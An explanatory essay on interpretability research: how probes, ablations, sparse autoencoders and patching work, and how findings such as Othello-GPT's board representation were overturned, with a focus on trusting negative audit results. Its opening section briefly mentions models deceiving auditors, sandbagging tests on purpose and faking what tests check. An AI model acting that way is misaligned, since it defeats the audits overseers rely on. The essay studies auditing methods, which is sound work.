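# Overturned interpretability findings and how far to trust a negative result

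## What interpretability claims say and what a negative result is

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers choose a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs are good, but nobody writes down the method that the finished network uses. Interpretability researchers try to recover that method. They ask what information a network holds while processing an input, where that information is, and which parts of the computation produce a given output. Later work has overturned or reinterpreted quite a few of their published findings, including reports that a network lacked some concept or ability.

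Reports of absence matter most in audits, which examine a model for dangerous abilities or tendencies. An auditor can use black-box methods, which rely only on a model's inputs and outputs, or white-box methods, which look at its internals. The usual argument for white-box methods is that a model might deceive the auditor. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model might underperform on a test on purpose, and that some training methods reward a model for faking whatever the test checks. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lists verifying the absence of a capability among the jobs that need internal analysis, arguing that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present.

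If auditors look inside a model and report that they found no deceptive representation, how much we learn depends on where they looked, what tools they used, and above all whether their search would have found one if it existed.

### What there is to look at

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which it then revises in a series of steps called layers. The numbers a network computes while processing an input are its *activations*. They change with every input, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. In each layer, attention heads move information from one token's list to another's, and then a block called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's list separately. Researchers usually use "neurons" to mean the individual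 units inside the MLP.

Most later work relies on a picture that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out. In it, a layer does not replace the list it receives. It reads from the list, computes something, and adds the result back in, so that all layers communicate through one shared running total, the *residual stream*. For a given token in a 50-layer model, the final list is a plain sum:

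h₅₀ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₅₀ + m₅₀)

Here h₀ is the token's starting list, and a and m are what each layer's attention heads and MLP add. Whatever a layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it.

A 50-layer model reading a 1,000-token document produces 50,000 of these lists, one per token per layer, and a search may cover only a few of them. The individual entries in a list also have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore search the stream for *directions*, which are fixed patterns across many entries. A *feature* is a single concept that the activations encode, often as one such direction. *Representation* is a broader term for information that the activations encode in a form the network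 can use.

### The tools, tried on a network with two numbers

A very small network can show how the main tools work and how each can miss something. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. Given a list x of five feature strengths, the network computes two numbers, h = Wx, and reconstructs x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU turns negative values into zero. When most features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, the network kept more than two by letting their directions overlap. In the most crowded case, it kept all five, with their directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart.

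For example, the two numbers could come from a chatbot writing a reply, with each spoke standing for a feature of that reply. Going round the wheel, the five features are that the reply is in French, contains computer code, contradicts facts the network has stored (a "falsehood"), asks a question, and is angry. Each feature is either on or off, and each spoke has length 1. A French reply produces the activation (1, 0), a reply with code (0.31, 0.95), and a falsehood (−0.81, 0.59). We read a feature by projecting the activation onto its spoke. The French reply scores 1 on French, 0.31 on each of the neighbouring spokes, and −0.81 on the two far ones. Then b subtracts 0.31 from every score and ReLU sets the negatives to zero, which leaves only French.

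*Superposition* is the hypothesis that large networks also store more concepts than they have neurons by letting them share directions. This is still disputed. Sharing directions causes interference. For a falsehood told in French, the two spokes add up to (0.19, 0.59), which lies exactly along the code spoke. French and falsehood each score 0.19, while code scores 0.62 even though it is absent. Such errors do little harm as long as the network's features rarely occur together.

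A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Researchers record activations on examples with and without the property, then fit a boundary, usually a straight one, between the two groups. A probe for falsehood would be right every time on English replies with one feature on at a time. High accuracy means that someone can decode the property from the activations, but not that the network uses it.

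To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers can switch off part of the network and see what changes, which is called *ablation*. One version removes each activation's component along a single direction. If w is the falsehood spoke, it replaces each activation h with h − (h·w)w. A change in behaviour suggests that the network relied on what was removed. But when features share directions, removing one also alters the others. The same operation on an honest French reply lowers its French score from 1 to 0.35, so a change in the output could come from weakening the French feature rather than from removing the falsehood feature.

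*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another to test what they cause. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "the capital of France is". The experimenter copies in activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is", one location at a time. If the answer switches from Paris to Rome, that location carries something that matters for the choice. The method only detects what differs between the two prompts. Both answers are cities, so the experiment can't detect what makes the model name a city. Likewise, patching between two false replies would reveal nothing about falsehood.

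A *circuit* is a set of connected model parts that researchers claim carry out one task together. In the toy network, one part might write the falsehood direction and a later part might read it and alter the wording. In the standard real example, a model completes repeated sequences, so given A B C A B it predicts C. One attention head copies information about each token to the position after it, so C carries a trace of the B before it. A later head, working at the second B, finds the token with that trace, which is C. Researchers test the claim by ablating the circuit, which should ruin the behaviour, and by disabling everything else, which should leave the behaviour intact. According to Barez and colleagues, small circuits rarely pass both tests, and a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour, so parts nobody has described may account for the rest.

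Researchers use a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, to try to avoid deciding beforehand what to look for, as they must with a probe. An SAE is a second network trained to approximate activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary: h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the entries and most of the numbers in z are zero. The original training method minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λΣ|z|, the approximation error plus a penalty for every entry in use. With a dictionary of five entries and enough replies to learn from, an SAE could recover the five spokes of the wheel without labels. With only four entries, it would have to merge two spokes or drop one. If the replies in its training data never included a falsehood, training would not push it to learn the spoke for falsehood, however large the dictionary.

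### Four statements that "not found" can stand for

Researchers who did not find a property in a model have often concluded that it is not there. Belinkov's (2021) critical review, *Probing Classifiers*, quotes some early examples. One group wrote that low classifier accuracy "suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Another wrote that a property is not encoded if no classifier can predict it, then corrected this in brackets to say that it is not encoded in a useful way. The correction changes the claim considerably, and there are at least four different claims to distinguish.

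One explanation for a negative result is that the information is absent. This can happen in the toy network. If it is trained on common features and falsehood is one of the three it drops, no method can recover falsehood from the network's two numbers. Readers generally take "no deceptive representation found" to mean this kind of absence. Even then, the absence holds only for the layers and tokens the auditors examined and the inputs they supplied. If a model deceives only in a situation that the test inputs never recreate, the feature may have been inactive throughout the tests.

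The information may instead be present but unused. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats these as separate conditions, since a probe may be able to decode information that later layers cannot use. Belinkov describes work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model's activations and found that a property could be easy to probe even when removing it made little difference to the model's predictions. Giulianelli and colleagues, by contrast, used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a model's activations, and the model got better at sentences that test subject-verb agreement. The distinction matters in an audit because a model may well encode what deception is, since its training text describes it, without any part of the model producing deceptive replies. It also means that a probe can detect information even when ablating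 it has no measured effect. Barez and colleagues warn that the lack of an effect is itself weak evidence of disuse, because the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same output by another route.

A tool can also miss information that is present in a form it cannot read. The French falsehood is an example. Its activation, (0.19, 0.59), lies on the line segment between the activation of a plain reply, (0, 0), and that of a reply with code, (0.31, 0.95). A straight boundary can't separate a point on a segment from both of the segment's ends, so no linear probe, however much data it gets, will flag the French falsehood and pass both innocent replies. The information is still present, since no other combination of the five on-off features produces that point, and a probe with a curved boundary would pick it out easily. An auditor could correctly report that a linear probe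 found no falsehood in the French replies and still wrongly conclude that the activations don't encode it. Barez and colleagues list that inference, from low probe accuracy to "not encoded", among the inappropriate uses of probing. A more powerful probe doesn't fully solve the problem, because a sufficiently flexible one may compute the property itself instead of reading it from the activations.

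Other tools can also give negative results that are impossible to interpret. When an SAE has no entry for a concept, Sharkey and colleagues suggest several possible reasons: the model may divide up the subject differently from the people studying it, the SAE's training data may have been too narrow, or its dictionary may be too small. Only the first of these is a fact about the model rather than the SAE.

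Finally, researchers may never have tested the tool on a known positive. This is a fact about the tool, so it leaves all the other possibilities open. Researchers can address this by building cases where they know the answer. For example, they can compile a short program directly into a network's weights and check whether their method recovers the known mechanism. For audits, they can train a *planted model* to have a known hidden behaviour and score detection methods against it.

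### Sensitivity and specificity

Two numbers summarise such a test. *Sensitivity* is the share of cases where the thing is present and the method finds it. *Specificity* is the share of cases where the thing is absent and the method reports nothing. If a method flags 14 of 20 models in which the thing was planted, its sensitivity is 70 per cent, and if it reports nothing on 45 of 50 models without it, its specificity is 90 per cent. (Barez and colleagues use "specific" differently, to describe a circuit whose parts serve the behaviour in question and not others.) A negative result is hard to interpret when the method's sensitivity is unknown, because a method that never detects anything would give the same result.

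Both numbers describe how a method performs on a particular set of test cases. The falsehood probe has a sensitivity of 100 per cent on the English replies it learned from, but zero on falsehoods in French if its threshold is high enough to avoid flagging replies with code. Testing it only in English would give a correct figure, but would leave out French, which is half of the probe's task.

Sharkey and colleagues think white-box evaluation is already feasible with crude tools, because a method that cannot distinguish recognising deception from causing it will flag both, and so can still help catch the dangerous one. This is a good argument for following up alarms, but it doesn't justify relying on the lack of an alarm, which requires a measurement of the method's sensitivity. The same requirement applies when Barez and colleagues give internal analysis the job of verifying absence. Given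 their own warning about probes, a failed probe can't verify absence.

### Three kinds of reversal

When later work overturns an interpretability finding, what it overturns may be a positive claim, a negative claim, or a description of a mechanism.

A positive claim is withdrawn when part of a network turns out not to represent or do what researchers said it did. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which people looked at the texts that most strongly activated a direction and said what the direction stood for. Each answer looked convincing by itself, but the answers changed dramatically depending on which collection the texts came from. These errors are false alarms, which better specificity would have prevented.

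A negative claim is overturned when a later search finds what researchers had reported missing. Work by Kissane and colleagues on refusal, the behaviour of turning down a harmful request, shows how easily this can happen. The SAEs they trained on general text mostly lacked a good entry for refusal, while those they trained on chat-formatted data had one. Anyone with only the general-text SAEs could have wrongly concluded that refusal had no tidy representation, when the choice of training data had left those SAEs without the sensitivity to detect it.

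A mechanism is redescribed when everyone still accepts that the network does the task, and perhaps even which parts are involved, but a new account says those parts do something different. Sharkey and colleagues list several phenomena for which different approaches have produced different explanations. Detection rates don't capture this sort of error, because nothing was missed or falsely reported. It still matters for safety, because people use descriptions of mechanisms to predict what a model will do on untested inputs, and two accounts that agree on every tested input can make different predictions about a new one. The newer account does not always last. Makelov and colleagues argued that one form of activation patching can produce illusory mechanisms, and Wu and colleagues then contested that argument.

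## Probes that learned the task themselves

Between about 2016 and 2019, researchers trained probes that could read grammar from language models' activations, such as parts of speech, phrase boundaries, and which noun is the subject of which verb. Many took the probes' high accuracy as evidence that the models had learned grammar on their own. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) made a striking case for this view in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They froze BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, and gave probes for eight labelling tasks access to more and more of its layers. Parts of speech became readable first, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which words refer to the same thing). Engineers used to arrange the steps of language software in much the same order.

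Tenney and colleagues also warned that a pattern their probe missed might still be there, and that finding a pattern doesn't show how the model uses it. Most of the later problems with probes fall under one of these warnings, but the first to surface was that a probe can score well even on a network that has learned no grammar.

### A network that had learned nothing

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, probed several LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word. One was untrained and still had its random starting weights. A part-of-speech probe trained on all the labelled data scored 93.7 per cent on this network and 97.0 per cent on the best trained one. Giving each word its most common tag, without using a network, scores 89.9 per cent.

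A network with random weights still gives each word an activation that depends on the word and its neighbours, so a probe with enough labelled examples can memorise which activations go with which tag. Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training probes to identify the neighbouring words instead of the tag, and the probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. They also cut the tagging probe's training data to 1 per cent. Its accuracy on the untrained network fell to 74.5 per cent, below the 81.8 per cent that the most-common-tag method reached with the same amount of data, while its accuracy on the best trained network was still 94.8 per cent. Training had therefore put something about grammar into the activations, but the 97 per cent accuracy with the full training data was poor evidence of this, because a probe on the untrained network had reached 93.7 per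 cent.

### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can do by memorization. They worked with ELMo, an LSTM language model, and newspaper sentences in which annotators had given every word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they replaced these tags with random ones. They drew one tag for each *word type*, meaning each distinct word, in proportion to how common the tags are in real text, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If the draw made "the" a plural noun, for example, it was labeled a plural noun in every sentence.

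The random labels have no grammar in them, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering what the draw gave it. It can still do well on new sentences, because most of the words in them also appeared in training. Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on both sets of labels and defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

These are their results for ELMo's first layer, in percentage points (rounding accounts for a stray tenth):

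| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real grammar task and by 21.6 points on the nonsense task. Shrinking that layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the grammar task and by 12.2 points on the nonsense task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it made the probe with one hidden layer slightly less selective.

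Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised its way to a high score, but not that it did. The linear probe's score of 97.2 suggests that much of the part-of-speech information is present in a simple form. Hewitt and Liang showed that accuracy alone doesn't justify the claim that "the model encodes grammar". Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the standard check in late 2026, though a control has to match the shortcut that the probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict whether copying an activation from a written chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. Copies from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by reading the position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 of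 the main probes still beat it.

### The case for the strongest probe

After 2019 the obvious advice was to keep probes simple. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite. If the question is how much information the activations R hold about a tag T, the natural measure is mutual information, the drop in uncertainty about T once we know R:

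I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before we know the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average prediction error in bits estimates it, and apart from sampling noise this estimate is never too low. For English, H(T) was 3.61 bits per word and the best probe on BERT left 0.23, so the activations contain at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A worse probe that left 1 bit would have given 2.61. Because a weak probe understates the information, researchers should use the best one they can train. On this view, Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe learned the task is a "false dichotomy", because a probe can only learn the task from information that the activations contain.

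Pimentel and colleagues also objected to the control task itself. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, and tagging it correctly takes context, but the control task gives it the same random label every time. A lookup table solves that task perfectly, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing ones that memorise poorly, although knowing a language is partly a matter of memory. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives another reason to doubt the control task. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5 per cent on random tags and so looked unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations encode word identity, so a high control score may reflect them as well as the probe.

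The mutual-information argument implies, as its proponents accept, that the activations of a whole sentence hold exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does, as long as no two sentences produce identical activations. The same would be true of an untrained network. Since the information is nearly always there, the useful question is how easily it can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues called for a rigorous measure of that but didn't propose one.

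Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had one to offer. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels and must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can send him a trained probe and then whatever corrections he needs, so the cost is

description length = bits to describe the probe + bits to correct its predictions.

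In a second version, Alice sends the labels in growing batches and both of them retrain a probe after each batch, so a pattern that takes many examples to learn requires more bits. In either version, researchers can use as flexible a probe as they like, because any memorising adds to the description length. On ELMo's first layer, a flexible probe scored 97.5 per cent on real tags and 91.9 on random ones, with description lengths of 85,000 and 470,000 bits. On the layer below, which holds word vectors without context, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3 against 93.7), but they still took more bits (267,000 against 163,000). Ranking by description length also put real tags ahead of random ones across ten probe settings, whereas ranking by accuracy gave the wrong order in eight of them.

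I think this settles most of the practical dispute over positive results, but less of the dispute over negative ones. The random tags took 470,000 bits, and the probe could still predict nine in ten of them, so a long description means that information is hard to extract, not that it is absent. To show that a model has organised its activations around grammar, a researcher should look for a short description or a selective probe. But a researcher who wants to show that a model holds no information about something, such as whether its own answer is false, has to try the strongest probe available, because the model's later layers are flexible networks and may extract information that a simple probe can't.

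### Does the model use it?

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues ran the removal experiments mentioned earlier, which found that a model may not need a property that is easy to probe. To remove a property from BERT's activations, they trained a linear probe to predict it, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

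Elazar and colleagues removed information about each of six properties from BERT's final activations and measured how well the model could still predict words. With words visible in the input, the intact activations identify the right word 94.1 per cent of the time. Removing coarse part-of-speech categories lowered this to 61.9 per cent, compared with 89.7 per cent for random deletion. The start of a phrase was also easy to probe, with 85.1 per cent accuracy compared with 59.3 per cent for guessing, but removing it left word prediction almost unchanged at 94.2 per cent. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal reduced word prediction accuracy.

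Elazar and colleagues also removed properties layer by layer, which changed the view of BERT as a pipeline. Tenney and colleagues had placed parts of speech in the early layers. When the words were visible, however, removing parts of speech affected prediction most in layer 11 of 12, with a loss of 41 points. When the words were masked, as in BERT's training, removal mattered most in layer 12 and around layer 3. The layer where a probe can read a property is thus a poor guide to where the model depends on it. Phrase boundaries had seemed unused at the top of the network, but removing them had some effect in the middle layers when words were masked, so that finding did not hold for the whole network.

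A verdict of "unused" can also be wrong because the removal failed. Many researchers delete only the one direction that their probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) did this in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, then trained a new probe on the altered activations. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked; in one, accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after. A second copy of the information would explain this. For example, if h = (y, y), deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, y), which disables the old probe but still contains y.

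In one pretrained model, deleting the single direction reduced task accuracy by 0.02 per cent, which would normally count as evidence that the model didn't need the information. When Jiang repeated the deletion as Elazar and colleagues had, the same model lost almost all its accuracy. In the two pretrained models Jiang highlights, full removal reduced accuracy by 71 and 89 per cent in relative terms, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by under 3 per cent. Retraining one probe after each deletion would have exposed the error.

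### How a restrained probe produces a false "absent"

Control tasks guard against false positives, but the usual ways of improving a probe's selectivity (fewer units, less data, a linear boundary) make it easier to miss information that is there. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, the untrained network's activations were the same whether the probe was trained on all the labels or 1 per cent of them. The probe beat the most-common-tag method by 3.8 points with all the labels, but fell 7.3 points short of it with 1 per cent. Someone who had run only the smaller experiment could have reported that the activations carry no information beyond the word itself.

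The choice of layer can matter even more. Zhang and Bowman also trained networks to copy their input, and in one of these a part-of-speech probe scored 92.1 per cent on the first layer and 70.7 on the second. Comparison with an untrained network is meant to prevent overclaiming, but it can lead to underclaiming. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 on an untrained stand-in. Selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one, so the probe had less access to word identity on the trained layer and must have used other information. As Hewitt and Liang point out, the accuracy scores alone might lead one to conclude that the second layer encodes nothing about parts of speech.

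*Amnesic Probing* contains the most direct demonstration that a linear probe can miss information a model still has. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any of BERT's first seven layers, linear probes on that layer did no better than chance, but probes on the following layers came within about 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. The later layers had rebuilt the information from what remained. This contradicts the paper's claim that a model cannot be using information if a probe for it does no better than chance, though Elazar and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that their method removes only linear information.

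As an invented example of this trade-off, suppose researchers test 100 properties of words, of which a model represents 40. With a flexible probe, they correctly identify 38 of the 40, but also wrongly identify 24 of the other 60 as represented, because the probe can memorise which words have them. With a restrained probe, they wrongly identify only 3 of those 60, but correctly identify only 24 of the 40.

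| | Flexible probe | Restrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 38/40 = 95% | 24/40 = 60% |
| Specificity | 36/60 = 60% | 57/60 = 95% |
| "Found" reports that are wrong | 24/62 = 39% | 3/27 = 11% |
| "Not found" reports that are wrong | 2/38 = 5% | 16/73 = 22% |

The restrained probe is the better choice for publishing a discovery, but it is four times as likely as the less restrained probe to be wrong when used to certify that a property is absent. Selectivity can't reveal this problem because it compares the probe's score with a score on a nonsense task, without testing whether the probe would detect a property known to be present.

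### Controls that undid results in 2026

Researchers still run into the original problem. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) set out to study what BERT's word vectors encode about concepts. They used a standard method, which trains a small model to predict from each word's vector the properties that people associate with the word. On 541 concepts and 2,526 properties, it scored 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the property lists from themselves, which gives a ceiling for the method, scored only 0.27, so BERT's vectors seemed to contain nearly everything there was to find.

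Then they shuffled the properties, keeping only the lists' sparsity and range of values. The score was 0.10 against a new ceiling of 0.13, so a score close to the ceiling is little evidence about meaning. In another test, they replaced the correct categories (what kind of thing each concept is) with random ones, and the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23.

These controls show that a high probe score isn't enough to establish that BERT's vectors encode concepts. They don't establish that the vectors lack this knowledge, as Abdelhalim and colleagues conclude. They describe the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the real ones, but their table lists 0.10 against 0.25, a gap that needs explaining. The test with random categories left all the other properties intact, so a small drop in score is weaker evidence than it seems. They also overreach in a second experiment, on attention, where they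 conclude that a token's activation no longer corresponds to that token because it grows less similar to its starting vector in deeper layers. Each layer adds to the starting vector in the residual stream, so one would expect the similarity to fall even if the activation still corresponded to the token.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) refutes a probing result more clearly, but its conclusions also go further beyond its evidence. Sahoo and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, 250 questions from each of three test sets, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (the last means choosing the best explanation). A linear probe on layer 32 told the three types apart with 100 per cent accuracy. A probe for which test set a question came from necessarily scored 100 per cent too, because each type of reasoning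 had its own test set. Any difference in vocabulary or layout between the test sets would have been enough to tell them apart, so the perfect score is no evidence that the model has separate ways of reasoning.

Sahoo and colleagues then subtracted from the activations whatever they could predict from the test set, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to 33.5 per cent, where chance is 33.3, and they concluded that no geometry specific to reasoning remained. That conclusion doesn't follow, because every deductive question came from one test set and every inductive question from another. Subtracting the effect of the test set therefore also removed any average difference between the types of reasoning. A linear probe's accuracy would have dropped to about chance even if the model represented those types perfectly.

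Their other evidence includes an attempt to push the model from one type of reasoning to another by adding a direction to its activations. Five of 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, so the experiment found no sign that the direction controls reasoning. It also had no positive control, so we don't know whether such a push would work even if the model did have separate modes. Finding out whether the model represents types of reasoning would require retraining the probe on questions in which each type appears in every format.

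## Representations reported absent and later found

Elazar and colleagues' linear probes missed part-of-speech information that BERT's later layers could still rebuild. A linear probe can also fail because researchers trained it to predict the wrong property. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on Othello moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022).

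In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. The transformer learned to predict the next move from lists of moves, such as C5, E6, F4, without being given the rules or any description of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was 0.02 per cent.

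To test whether the network represents the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4 per cent of squares at every layer, not much better than the 26.7 per cent on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7 per cent, against 25.4 per cent on the untrained network, so the probes' extra capacity could not by itself explain the improvement. The researchers concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

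They also tested whether the network uses this representation of the board. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output showed that one square had changed colour, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves left out, from 2.68 to 0.12. Even for positions that no legal game can produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

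### The same board with different labels

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, went back to the same network. (Wattenberg had also worked on the first study.) They kept the linear probe but changed the labels. On odd-numbered moves, they called black discs "mine" and white discs "yours", and on even-numbered moves they swapped the two. These are the lowest error rates at any layer in the two studies:

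| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

The square D5, which starts the game white, shows why the labels matter so much in a short legal game. Suppose the activations contain two numbers, r and s. The first, r, is +1 when the disc on D5 is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours". The second, s, is +1 on odd moves and −1 on even ones.

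| Move | D5 afterwards | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Black C5, flipping D5 | Black | +1 | +1 |
| 2. White E6 | Black | −1 | −1 |
| 3. Black F4 | Black | +1 | +1 |
| 4. White C4, flipping D5 | White | −1 | +1 |
| 5. Black F6 | White | +1 | −1 |

A linear probe for colour computes ar + bs + c and outputs "black" when the total is positive. To be right after moves 1 and 2, it needs a + b + c and −a − b + c both to be positive. These add up to 2c, so c must be positive. To be right after moves 4 and 5, it needs a − b + c and −a + b + c both to be negative. These also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No linear probe can therefore be right after all four moves, however much data it gets. A nonlinear probe can multiply r by s, which gives +1 whenever D5 is black and −1 whenever it is white. A linear probe for "mine" needs only r.

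This also roughly explains the linear colour probes' error rates. About 53 per cent of squares are empty, and Nanda and colleagues could identify which ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy right after the first layer's attention heads. A probe that got every empty square right and guessed the colour of the rest would be wrong on half of the other 47 per cent, or 23.5 per cent of all squares. That falls between the two observed error rates, 20.4 and 25.0 per cent.

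The network uses the new directions. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to the residual stream at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method and 2.72 with no intervention. When they erased a disc instead, they got 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the earlier method. They also found attention heads that attend only to every second move, and so to the moves of a single player.

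The case for a board representation has since become stronger. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven other language models on Othello and recovered the board from them with up to 99 per cent accuracy. Late in a game, however, Othello-GPT often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that, in addition to using the board representation, it has a shortcut for nearly full boards.

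Nanda and colleagues say that their results don't contradict the earlier ones. This is true of the measurements, because colour is hard to read with a linear probe. The mistake was to infer from this that the board has no simple linear form. The researchers chose black and white as their variables, and Nanda and colleagues describe the danger of such choices as "projecting our preconceptions". If Li and colleagues had tried only linear probes, they could easily have reported that the network has no representation of the board.

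An auditor could ask the wrong question in the same way. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and encodes whether its answer agrees with the user and, separately, whether the user is right. Its answer is true if it agrees with a user who is right or disagrees with one who is wrong, so truth depends on agreement and the user's correctness in the same way that D5's colour depends on r and s. A linear probe for truth would fail, although the model encodes both facts needed to work it out.

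### Little planning in a small model

The main difficulty in research on planning has been generalising from one model to another. A language model produces one token at a time, but its activations at each token remain available at later ones, so it could use one token to prepare for another several words ahead.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, changed the training procedure to test whether a model prepares information for later tokens. Ordinarily, an error at the twentieth token also adjusts the computations at earlier tokens that contributed to it. They blocked those adjustments. The resulting "myopic" model can still use its earlier activations, but it isn't trained to make them useful later. If the ordinary model does much better, it must be preparing information in advance.

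The researchers first tested the method on an artificial task that is very hard to do without computing some values ahead of time. In one version, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. The method can therefore detect advance computation when it is present. On real text, with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design, the difference was small. The loss (a model's average surprise at the next token) was 3.28 for the ordinary model and 3.40 for the myopic model. A model that could use only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept 94 per cent of the benefit of earlier text.

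Wu and colleagues concluded only that small models don't prepare for future tokens to a significant extent. They found that preparation mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. Their measure is also an average over ordinary text. A model could plan every rhyme it writes and hardly affect the average, because so little text rhymes.

### Planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before choosing a word that rhymes and makes sense.

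To trace how the model arrived at "rabbit", the researchers trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and imitates what the MLPs compute using a dictionary of features, in this case 30 million. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line.

To test whether those features influenced the ending, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at one token position at a time. This changed the last word of the line when done at the newline, but had no effect at any other position they tried. If the model had been improvising, the intervention should have worked at the positions just before the rhyme rather than at the newline.

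The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. Suppressing only the "rabbit" features changed the line to "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the "like a" that had introduced "rabbit". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the features for a new word made the model end its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases.

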